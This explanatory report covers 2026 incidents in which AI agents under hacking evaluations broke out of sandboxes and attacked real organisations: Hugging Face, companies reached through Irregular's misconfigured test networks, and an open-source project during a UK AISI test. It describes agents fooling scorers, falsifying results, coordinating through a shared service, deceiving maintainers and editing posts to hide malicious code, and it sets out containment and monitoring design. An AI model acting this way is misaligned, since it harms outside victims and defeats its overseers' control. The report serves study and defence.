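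Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of its servers, gain administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and download four private collections of source code. They got from the first server to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over the whole attack, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Each failure set the agents back very little, so they could keep trying.

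Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools and locked the agents out on 13 July. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), published three days later, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets and did not know who was responsible, but it had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited, and noted that Hugging Face had already reported it to the police.

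Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. Cyber safeguards had been off for the attacker, but they were on in these models and blocked the investigators, because the requests contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, the downloadable Chinese model, which it ran on its own machines.

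OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems, where agents had continued to extend their control after losing access to Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face recognised from its own investigation, which connected the two cases. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

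Twelve days had passed since the agents first got out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, highlighted how long OpenAI had been unaware of the breach. The agents' attack on OpenAI itself triggered the alert that led to the discovery. If they had left the company's systems alone after 13 July, the discovery might have taken longer. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server, however, and would probably have led to OpenAI eventually.

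OpenAI said in July that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, two of them only to read data. It distinguished this from breaking into the services. That distinction is fair when judging how secure the services were, but it matters less to the account owners.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

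Some agents assigned work to others, and some agreed to collect information for the group through experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. A few refused to take part in the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their task but carried on, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

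Wijk and colleagues also revised OpenAI's first account of the motive, which was that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without carrying out the intended attack. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent most of their effort learning how the scorer worked and how to fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to understand and fool the scorer, while about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

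OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved any agent's score. Keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the main motive for the attack. Telling the agents how the scorer worked might have done so, but they could then have submitted their improvised flags and received full marks for an ability they had not shown.

The investigation had considerable limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed in advance on seven questions and a period ending on 13 July. This scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked, and how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access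 to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

They needed that access because nobody could read some 1,300 very long transcripts in six days. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and caught it making mistakes and judging the agents too charitably. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quotes Greenblatt's half-joking name for the project, a "slop-vestigation". The figure of 1,200 is probably more reliable than that of 700, because a simple text search can identify the agents that used the board, while deciding which agents joined the attack takes judgement. The split between motives is even less reliable, because the investigators did not have time to check the AI's classifications in detail.

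The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, since about 7 per cent contained at least one result that an agent had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. Evaluators therefore need an independent record to check transcripts against, such as a network traffic log that the agent cannot reach.

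### Weighing the causes

Weak containment is the most direct explanation. The design failed at the package service, the one connection OpenAI had chosen to permit. OpenAI's block on direct internet traffic worked, and even an agent that had broken out of its container could not get past it until it went through that service.

The July incident was less a matter of bad luck than the term "zero-day" suggests. Agents had already got out through the same service in May and taken control of it in June. The service's maker later credited OpenAI with reporting eight flaws, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. OpenAI could not have known that number on 7 July, but it had good reason to expect that agents would find more flaws in a service they had just controlled for more than a week. Blocking one flaw was therefore a weak basis for restarting.

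Impossible tasks also played a large part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one ((93/198) ÷ (7/700)).

This is strong evidence that agents turned to the board when they were stuck, but the effect of a task's difficulty is harder to separate from the effect of the time spent on it. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board, and an agent with an unsolvable task will tend to use all the time it has. Not every stuck agent joined. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved task, nearly four times the number that used the board.

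OpenAI's figure may understate the number of impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent cannot be solved with the intended vulnerability. If they are right, this applies to at least 269 tasks, and models had already produced correct flags for at least 71 of them by some unintended method. Models would then have been getting credit for cheating before July. Removing such tasks is hard because it is often difficult to tell whether a vulnerability can be exploited, and the tasks that no model has solved are also the ones that would reveal a new ability.

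A third explanation is that training had rewarded shortcuts. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one training run, especially when their tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned rewards for it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program got hold of the hidden original, copied it, and received a high score.

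This evidence comes only from OpenAI, because training was outside the investigators' remit. OpenAI had also improved its search for such behaviour after learning what to look for, which would raise the number of cases it found. But the better search alone would not explain why the rate rose during a single run, so the increase is probably real. Training this particular model cannot fully explain the attack, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined it.

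OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, and attempts to compromise infrastructure fell by up to a factor of 100. Adding an instruction to stay within bounds looks like an easy improvement, since an evaluator can do it while leaving the cyber classifiers off. Forlini noted that OpenAI has not published the prompt it used in July, which makes it hard to judge how much clearer the instructions could have been. If use of the board had fallen by a similar factor, about 12 agents would have used it instead of 1,200. They would probably have got less far into Hugging Face, since that attack drew on hundreds of agents, but one is enough to find a way out.

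Slow escalation was probably the easiest failure to avoid. People at OpenAI saw the message board in late May and again on 27 June, and they found that agents had taken over the service on 5 July. Stopping the run on 27 June might have led someone to ask, before OpenAI launched tens of thousands more agents, why isolated agents were talking to each other. It would not have repaired the service or changed the models. Staff treated the July compromise mainly as a flaw to repair. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response.

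These causes worked together, but an evaluator can address only some of them. A testing firm or government institute cannot retrain a developer's model, but it can remove a shared service, check its tasks, and stop a run after the first unexplained connection. Cotra told Axios that concentrating only on securing the test environment is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for any remaining holes. This is a good reason for developers to change how they train models, but containment remains just as important in the meantime because nobody can yet confirm that a new model has lost the motive to escape.

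### Why a shared service is a weak point

The package service created two separate problems. It had an internet connection, so an agent that exploited it could reach the outside, and all the runs shared it, so agents could pass on what they learned. Giving each run its own copy would have prevented the message board, but every copy would have had the same flaws. If the runs had shared a copy with no internet connection, the agents would have stayed inside but could still have communicated through it.

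Sharing also makes rare discoveries more dangerous. A flaw that only one agent in ten thousand could find is a small danger if the discovery ends with that agent's run. A message board makes the discovery available to other running agents within minutes, and to agents that start days later. OpenAI's agents used one to pass on credentials, working tools and half-finished research. Treating their runs as independent was therefore misleading, because by 11 July hundreds of them were working on one project.

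An evaluator who can't restrict a package service as tightly as the guards in the Johns Hopkins range prototype could instead fill a read-only package library before the test and give each run its own copy. Agents would sometimes lack a tool, but they couldn't write notes in the library.

### OpenAI's new network rules

OpenAI first blocked outbound traffic from its research containers on 20 July, and later removed the package service from them. Staff then reviewed workloads one by one before letting them resume, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

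Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning for models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* explains that the company was responding to the July incident and also to internal tests, which had suggested that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

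The lasting changes, which OpenAI was still introducing in late August, are strictest for high-risk work. The model's code has to run in a virtual machine, with separate network controls at the sandbox and across the wider group of machines, so that a single failure does not allow an escape. High-risk work cannot have an internet route, even an indirect one through another service. If a task needs online material, the agent may use only a service that supplies cached copies. Less risky research may fetch live pages with case-by-case approval.

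OpenAI also wants to prevent a compromised machine from changing the boundary that contains it. On 19 July, agents with administrator access set up new entry points that could have exposed some of the company's research systems to the internet. If the same administrator account controls both layers of protection, an agent that steals it can remove both at once. The layers are therefore only as independent as the accounts and software that manage them, and OpenAI has published little about how it separates those accounts and software.

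The ban on indirect routes brings OpenAI closer to the practice on air-gapped networks. The air-gap control that matters most here is limiting transfers to one direction. In July, an inward-only link would have stopped the agents' requests at the boundary, whatever flaws the package service had. Scanning incoming software for malware would not have helped, because the danger was in what the agents sent out.

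A cache with no live connection can provide much of the same protection. But it is still a computer that answers agents' requests automatically, so agents can look for flaws in it, and if it has any connection beyond the sandbox, they may find a way to use that connection. The new design is a compromise between the old sandbox and the fully sealed one that the experts told Alspach might be necessary.

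### Whether the changes have held

On the weekend of 19 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI described its reforms, agents escaped a sandbox again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades made after July were insufficient. This time monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half more hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

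OpenAI noticed the escape far sooner than it had in July. But the plan was that no single failure would open a route to the internet, and a model had found one anyway. OpenAI was still moving workloads to the new standard in late August, so the escape may have happened somewhere that lacked some of the protections. If so, it would reflect worse on the decision to resume training before the move was complete than on the design.

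In August OpenAI said that the July events had not affected its customers' data, but on 25 September Fortune reported that rogue OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Even if the leak is unrelated to the July events, readers can no longer rely on the August statement to judge what OpenAI's agents have exposed.

The escapes from hardened virtual machines that OpenAI disclosed in October came from a deliberate exercise, which is a much better way to find a weakness than learning about it from a victim. The escapes also support the decision to have a second network layer.

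None of these reports shows how many attempts the new controls have stopped. Blocked attempts rarely make the news, so the public record tends to make any controls look worse than they are. The rate of successful escapes per thousand attempts, before and after the changes, would be much more informative.

One blocked or at least unfinished attempt did become public in November. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, described an internal research model that tried to reach the internet after its permitted connection stopped working. Similarly, the agent in May had started looking for a way out when it could not reach the documents it needed. Evaluators could make this less likely by pausing the run when a permitted service fails, before the agent starts looking for a replacement.

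## An internet connection nobody knew was open: the tests run by Irregular

Irregular assesses unreleased models for several AI developers. Some of its test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, and in 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used that connection to attack real organisations. Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, these models did not first have to find flaws in a package service.

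Anthropic found the first signs of this on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its old transcripts. It stopped its hacking tests that day and told Irregular four days later. Neither company had known about the connection. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three victims it then knew of, and neither had noticed the attack.

The connection was probably open for about five months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the earliest known attack to January. A second model later got out by the same route, in a run where the model mentioned June 2026 in its written reasoning.

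### One scenario, several developers

In one scenario Irregular has described, the model has to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data in the company's database. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name. They normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but this time they missed a little-known one.

The overlap would have been harmless on a sealed network, where agents could not have reached the real website. With internet access, an agent that searched for the company by name could find a real one and attack it.

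Irregular says every disclosure after Anthropic's first one concerned this single scenario. The developers' own statements only partly support that, though OpenAI's fits well. OpenAI reported on 4 August that the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and that a model had broken into the real site and then operated it using credentials it found.

Meta's incident is harder to link to the scenario. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), in a letter questioning Meta's safeguards, dates the company's disclosure to 5 August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta as blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular and comparing the attack to those at other companies. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement brief and vague. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity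 Testing*, cites a source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the victim's internal systems. None of these sources mentions a matching name, so the link depends on Irregular's account.

Google was the last lab to confirm a case. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that on 18 September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. The fictional company in the test again shared its name with a real one, and Irregular confirmed that the same security issues were responsible. Google had known since late July but felt that the attacks did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Irregular wrote that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment before publishing its own account. However,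 Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) dates that account before Google's confirmation, so the account's first readers would not have known that Google was involved.

One matching name also cannot explain all three victims. Irregular mentions only one case in which a model moved on to a site with a similar name, but two of the Gemini runs reached other companies. Either Irregular's account was incomplete or some of Google's incidents had a different origin.

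The single-scenario description doesn't fit most of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic says that the three it disclosed in July each involved a different fictional scenario, and that a fourth, which it found in August, came from another challenge. Only one of the four involved the matching name, so a better name would have prevented only that incident.

Accounts differ on why the internet was reachable. OpenAI and Meta call it a misconfiguration. Anthropic does too, but also blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures for tests that typically had internet access. Irregular maintains that the access was unintentional. If the source is right, some machines may have been set up much as Irregular's staff expected, and Anthropic was mistaken about the setup. Checking the settings would not reveal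 that kind of error without a record of what both sides wanted.

### What Anthropic's models did outside the test

Anthropic's four incidents cover seven runs, because the model attacked the same company in four runs of one test. Each incident involved a different Claude model.

| Model | Effect outside the test | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget |
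| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a real company's systems and, in the most aggressive run, downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | Entered one company's systems and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

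Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new software to inspect it. The public registry removed the software in less than an hour. The harm could have been much worse if ordinary programmers had installed it.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 wrote that it was looking at a real company's site with real users. It still assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the name was right. None of its four runs stopped over signs that the target was real.

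Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, and never seriously revisited the question. When the security companies' scanners installed its software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

The research model used roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. About 600 actions later, it recognised a company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. The early version of Opus 4.6 treated the machines it found as part of the exercise. It never described its surroundings as simulated, and its reasoning never addressed whether it had permission to attack the machines.

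In three of the incidents, the agent had lost its target or got stuck before it went elsewhere. Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but an error in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found the real company. OpenAI's agents had also turned to their message board mostly for tasks that no model had solved.

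The exception is Mythos 5, which reached the internet after about 30 actions and had settled on its plan by the 70th action. Anthropic considers this incident the most worrying of the four, and a failed search for a missing target does not explain it.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. It had told the models that they had no internet access, and their reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied on the models' statements alone to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they are doing, and for recklessness, which means continuing to pursue the task even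 when this could cause harm.

Much of the new evidence came from resampling. The researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, changed something in it, and had the model continue from there. They repeated this many times to measure how often the model still took the harmful action.

One experiment made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing the software. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45 per cent. This suggests that a mistaken belief was not the whole problem. Only a blunt statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing by its original route, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

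A reminder of the task's scope also worked, but its effect weakened within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40 per cent when it had taken three turns since then. Evaluators could therefore repeat the scope during a run, since the model may reach a relevant decision hundreds of turns after reading it at the start.

By contrast, evidence that the company was a long-established business made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's behaviour, which makes sense because the model had already identified the company as real. But when the researchers added a notice forbidding access, the share of replays in which the model accessed the company's system fell from about 69 to 23 per cent, and nearly all the remaining access was read-only. A firm note from the operator reduced the share to zero.

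The experiments also weakened the most hopeful part of the July account. Anthropic had taken some comfort from its newest model, the research model, having stopped on its own. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have needed more than 120 actions to reach a 50 per cent chance of having stopped. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

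Another test compared how Mythos 5 read the evidence in and out of context. Separate copies of the model, each shown one piece of output from the run, judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1 per cent of its actions. This gap probably overstates the bias, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the question itself. The copies also hadn't read the statement that there was no internet access. The resampling results are stronger evidence because they compare the same model in the same situation with one thing changed.

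The replays also have limits. Each begins partway through a run in which the model has already behaved badly, which may make more bad behaviour more likely. Another model wrote some of the simulated responses, and automatic graders classified most of the results. Anthropic also looked inside the models for signs of doubts that their reasoning left out, and found some, but considers them inconclusive.

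The investigation is Anthropic's own, but the company has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check that part. METR agreed to conduct an independent eight-week investigation, which it and Anthropic can extend. Its investigators are to have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's work on METR's behalf in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they used only the company's August risk report and did not investigate the incidents.

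Anthropic has an interest in how readers see its models, but its September conclusion is less flattering to the company than its July one. In July it blamed the set-up, which put much of the responsibility on a contractor. Its September conclusion that the models' reasoning was to blame puts more of the responsibility on Anthropic, because it trained them.

### Trying the same situation on newer models

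Anthropic then simulated the situation. It gave each model a capture-the-flag task on an imitation internet, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs respectively.

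The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but not better than the models before it. Opus 4.6 caused severe harm in 21 per cent of runs and Opus 4.7 in 22 per cent. Mythos 5 therefore looks unusually bad rather than typical of earlier models.

Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact percentages. An automated auditor ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed test would probably give lower rates. Nobody knows how often real use creates the same conditions. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only after their output correctly identified the environment as simulated. Attacking a victim that a model has identified as fake harms nobody, so the results may be weak evidence of what it would do to a real one.

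This problem is hard to avoid because nobody can ethically run the test on real victims. A more convincing simulation would help, but the better it is, the more developers learn about the narrow case of a model that cannot tell the simulation from reality.

A second set of simulated tasks measured how often models tried to escape a sandbox during ordinary programming work. The improvement is clearer here. Mythos 5 tried in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. The oldest models also had high rates, so this time the general trend is downward.

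Anthropic found no single cause for the behaviour of Mythos 5, but it now considers its choice between two versions of the model a mistake. One version had practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that this practice made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without it much more usable, so that version became Mythos 5. In a later experiment, extra training of this kind reduced biased reasoning from an average of about 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale.

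Training on flawed tasks may have the opposite effect. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's production models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat did so in 38 per cent of runs. The result supports OpenAI's suspicion that rewarding shortcuts in training contributed to its own incident.

### What a false statement does to containment

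Anthropic stated in its prompts that the environment was a simulation without internet access. If an agent accepts this, the obvious explanation for any website it finds is that the evaluator built an imitation, and each realistic detail looks like evidence of careful design.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent starts with a 50 per cent estimate that a connection is real rather than simulated, then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Its estimate should rise to about 95 per cent. If a trusted evaluator's statement had lowered the starting estimate to 1 per cent, the same evidence would raise it only to about 17 per cent.

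But a second, independent piece of equally strong evidence would raise that 17 per cent to about 80, and a third to about 99. A false statement can therefore excuse an agent's first mistakes fairly well, but not ignoring many hours of contrary evidence. This roughly reconciles the July and September accounts. Anthropic's false statement made the models' initial mistake reasonable, and the models' own bias helped prolong it.

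Even the low estimate was reason enough to stop some of these actions. A person who thought there was a 17 per cent chance of attacking a real company would normally stop and ask. When Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing despite having estimated a 5 per cent chance that its target was real, the model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent and carried on.

The false statement that the network had no outside connection misled Opus 4.7 in a different way. The model had identified the company as real, but it treated being able to reach the company as evidence of permission. The statement made that inference look sound, because anything an agent can reach on an isolated network must belong to the exercise.

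Anthropic's training may have made the models more likely to believe the statement. Much of that training takes place in simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. When it is wrong, the evaluator has to rely on the network's isolation to prevent harm.

In its August guidance, Anthropic tells evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that there is no access. An instruction still applies when somebody has misconfigured the network. An agent that finds an open connection then learns that it could break a rule, whereas the old wording would have led it to learn that it had been given a false description of its environment.

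### Would a sealed network have been enough?

Many of those involved regard the models' behaviour as secondary. Irregular thinks the shared scenario revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website lacked common protections and most leading models could break into it. Google did not consider its incidents misalignment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* called the pattern a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since one contractor had built all four of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic agrees that none of its four incidents would have happened if the networks had been isolated as intended.

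This explanation is very likely true of these particular cases. The agents didn't have to defeat a barrier to get online, and they couldn't have reached the outside victims if the connection had been closed. The explanation also leads to the easiest remedy. An evaluator can close a connection in an afternoon, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will reason fairly about evidence after 20 hours of work.

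The damage done through the open connection also seems to have depended on which model found it. By Google's account, Gemini stopped once it recognised that it had entered real companies' systems. Google has an obvious interest in that account, and Gemini had already broken in by the time it stopped. Opus 4.7 had a similar opportunity but continued in all four runs.

It is also uncertain what the agents would have done if the internet connection had been closed. An agent that has lost its target and cannot give up may start looking for flaws in the sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did in the package service. Mythos 5's record in the simulated sandbox tests suggests that it might well have tried. Isolation would have made these incidents a harder test of the barrier, which would probably have held in 2025 but might not hold against the models of late 2026.

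### Checks, names and written agreements

The simplest fix is to test from inside the network, before every run, whether it can reach anything outside, much as the Johns Hopkins range prototype repeated its isolation checks. If Irregular had done this from January onwards, it would have had months of opportunities to find the fault.

A check for internet access has to cover every machine in the test. In the test with the matching name, the agent's container had direct internet access. In the tests of the research model and the early version of Opus 4.6, only the practice targets did. An evaluator who checked only the agent's machine would have missed the connections in those two tests.

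Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model under test look for weaknesses, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape. The model should be told to stop and report if it succeeds. People should closely supervise the escape attempt, which should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This goes further than an ordinary range check because it can reveal an unknown flaw as well as an open connection. It also takes time, which is scarce when a whole evaluation has to fit into two or three days.

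Anthropic also requires confirming beforehand that a task can be solved. This would remove one common reason for agents to look elsewhere, but it might not have helped in two of the four incidents. The research model's target worked until it shut down, and Opus 4.6 broke a target that had been working, so both tests would probably have passed the check.

A reliable way for the models to quit would have been more useful there. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task within four turns of losing its target in every replay. Opus 4.6 had already been trying to quit. An exit command is easy to add, and evaluators can test it before a run like any other part of the set-up.

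Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, because somebody may register a matching website after the first check. It would be more dependable to use names with an ending that internet standards reserve for testing and examples, such as ".test". Nobody can register these names on the public internet, but they make the exercise look artificial. An evaluator who needs a realistic name could register the domain and keep control of it. Neither precaution prevents an agent from reaching a company with a similar name, so they are useful only in addition to isolation.

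The requirements apply to organisations that use their own sandboxes or agents to run hacking tests on Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic says it also follows them internally, and it has resumed outside testing under them. If an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

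Irregular plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers. OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on isolation, internet access, credentials and the conditions for stopping a test. To write such an agreement, Anthropic and Irregular would have had to compare their expectations before the first run, and whoever checks the network would be able to check it against the agreed terms.

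## Scope and authorisation: red-team rules and the UK test with open internet access

Anthropic and Irregular lacked a clear written agreement about what their test network could reach. Human red teams depend much more on such agreements because they attack live systems with no closed network around them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave AI agents similar freedom through open internet access, without telling them what they must not do with it.

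### How red teams work on live systems

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) treats the rules of engagement as the source of the testers' authority. Once the client has signed them, the team can carry out the activities they cover without asking again.

In the guide's template, the client lists the systems that the team may test, by network address where that makes sense, and an "exclude list" of systems that it must leave alone. The two sides settle the dates and hours of the test and how the team will handle any data it obtains. They also exchange emergency contacts and agree on what would halt the test and how it could resume. A rule about resuming would have been useful to OpenAI in July, when it restarted its hacking tests after blocking only one of the package service's flaws.

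Financial regulators have developed these rules furthest, because a careless test of a bank could stop real payments. The European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a common framework for red-team tests of financial firms, in 2018 and revised it in 2025 to match new EU law. For at least 12 weeks, testers imitate a particular criminal or state group and attack the live systems behind the firm's most important functions. Most of the firm's staff, including its defenders, do not know about the test, so the firm can see how they react.

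A small control team inside the firm knows about the test. It manages the risks, gets progress updates from the testers, and can halt the test if a system might be damaged. If the defenders notice the attack and are about to call the police, the control team can step in. Some actions, such as destroying equipment or endangering a critical service, are off limits whatever the testers might learn from them. CBEST, which the Bank of England launched in 2014, has a similar control group and requires accredited testers.

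Under TIBER-EU, the control team can also give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as a password or an account they failed to obtain themselves, so that they can go on to the next stage. Testers who are blocked therefore have an approved alternative to attacking somebody else's systems. The final report records the help.

All this works partly because a few people can keep track of what a human team is doing. A control team that hears from its testers regularly over 12 weeks has time to object to a plan before they carry it out. OpenAI's agents took thousands of actions within a few days in their attack on Hugging Face, and no control team could have discussed each one.

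### Two testers at an Iowa courthouse

Written permission covers only what the person giving it has the authority to permit. Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the security company Coalfire entered the Dallas County courthouse in Adel, Iowa. The state's court administration had hired Coalfire to test the security of its buildings and records. When the alarm went off, they waited for the police and showed them a letter naming the officials who had authorised the work.

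Deputies phoned the contacts and confirmed the story. The sheriff arrested the testers anyway, arguing that the county owned the courthouse and the state had no right to let anyone break into it. Prosecutors charged them with burglary, reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped the case in January 2020. In January 2026 the county agreed to pay the two men $600,000 to settle their lawsuit.

The state and Coalfire had also understood their agreement differently. It listed the courthouse and allowed physical attacks, but the court administration said it had not intended or expected anyone to force their way into a building. More careful drafting would have fixed that misunderstanding, but the test would still have needed the county's authorisation, because the state had no authority over the county's building.

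The same limit applies to AI tests. An evaluator can authorise an agent to attack the evaluator's own practice network but not a stranger's software project, however the prompt is worded.

In the Iowa case, the testers stayed where they were, explained who they were, and gave the deputies someone to call. That kept the situation from getting worse, and the county suffered little more than a false alarm.

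### What happened in the UK test

UK AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges to compare a new range with an existing one. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. They had internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time.

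Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten runs took 19 actions outside the intended scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one run. The institute describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, most of them part of one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

That agent found a public open-source project and wrongly concluded that it was part of the exercise. It tried to get malicious code into the project and to deceive the real people who could approve it. Willison (2026) reproduces the institute's 34.5-hour timeline of the run. A maintainer, one of the project's volunteers, refused the code. Another person suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly reach. When that person warned others publicly, the agent denied that anything was wrong and edited its earlier posts to make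 them look harmless.

The agent compares poorly with DeMercurio and Wynn here. A human tester who is challenged should stop and identify themselves. When someone challenged the agent in public, it considered taking on a new identity so that it could continue.

The institute found no resulting harm. It worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. But it acknowledged that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant. If the person who opened the code had been less suspicious, the agent might have reached an ordinary computer instead of an isolated one.

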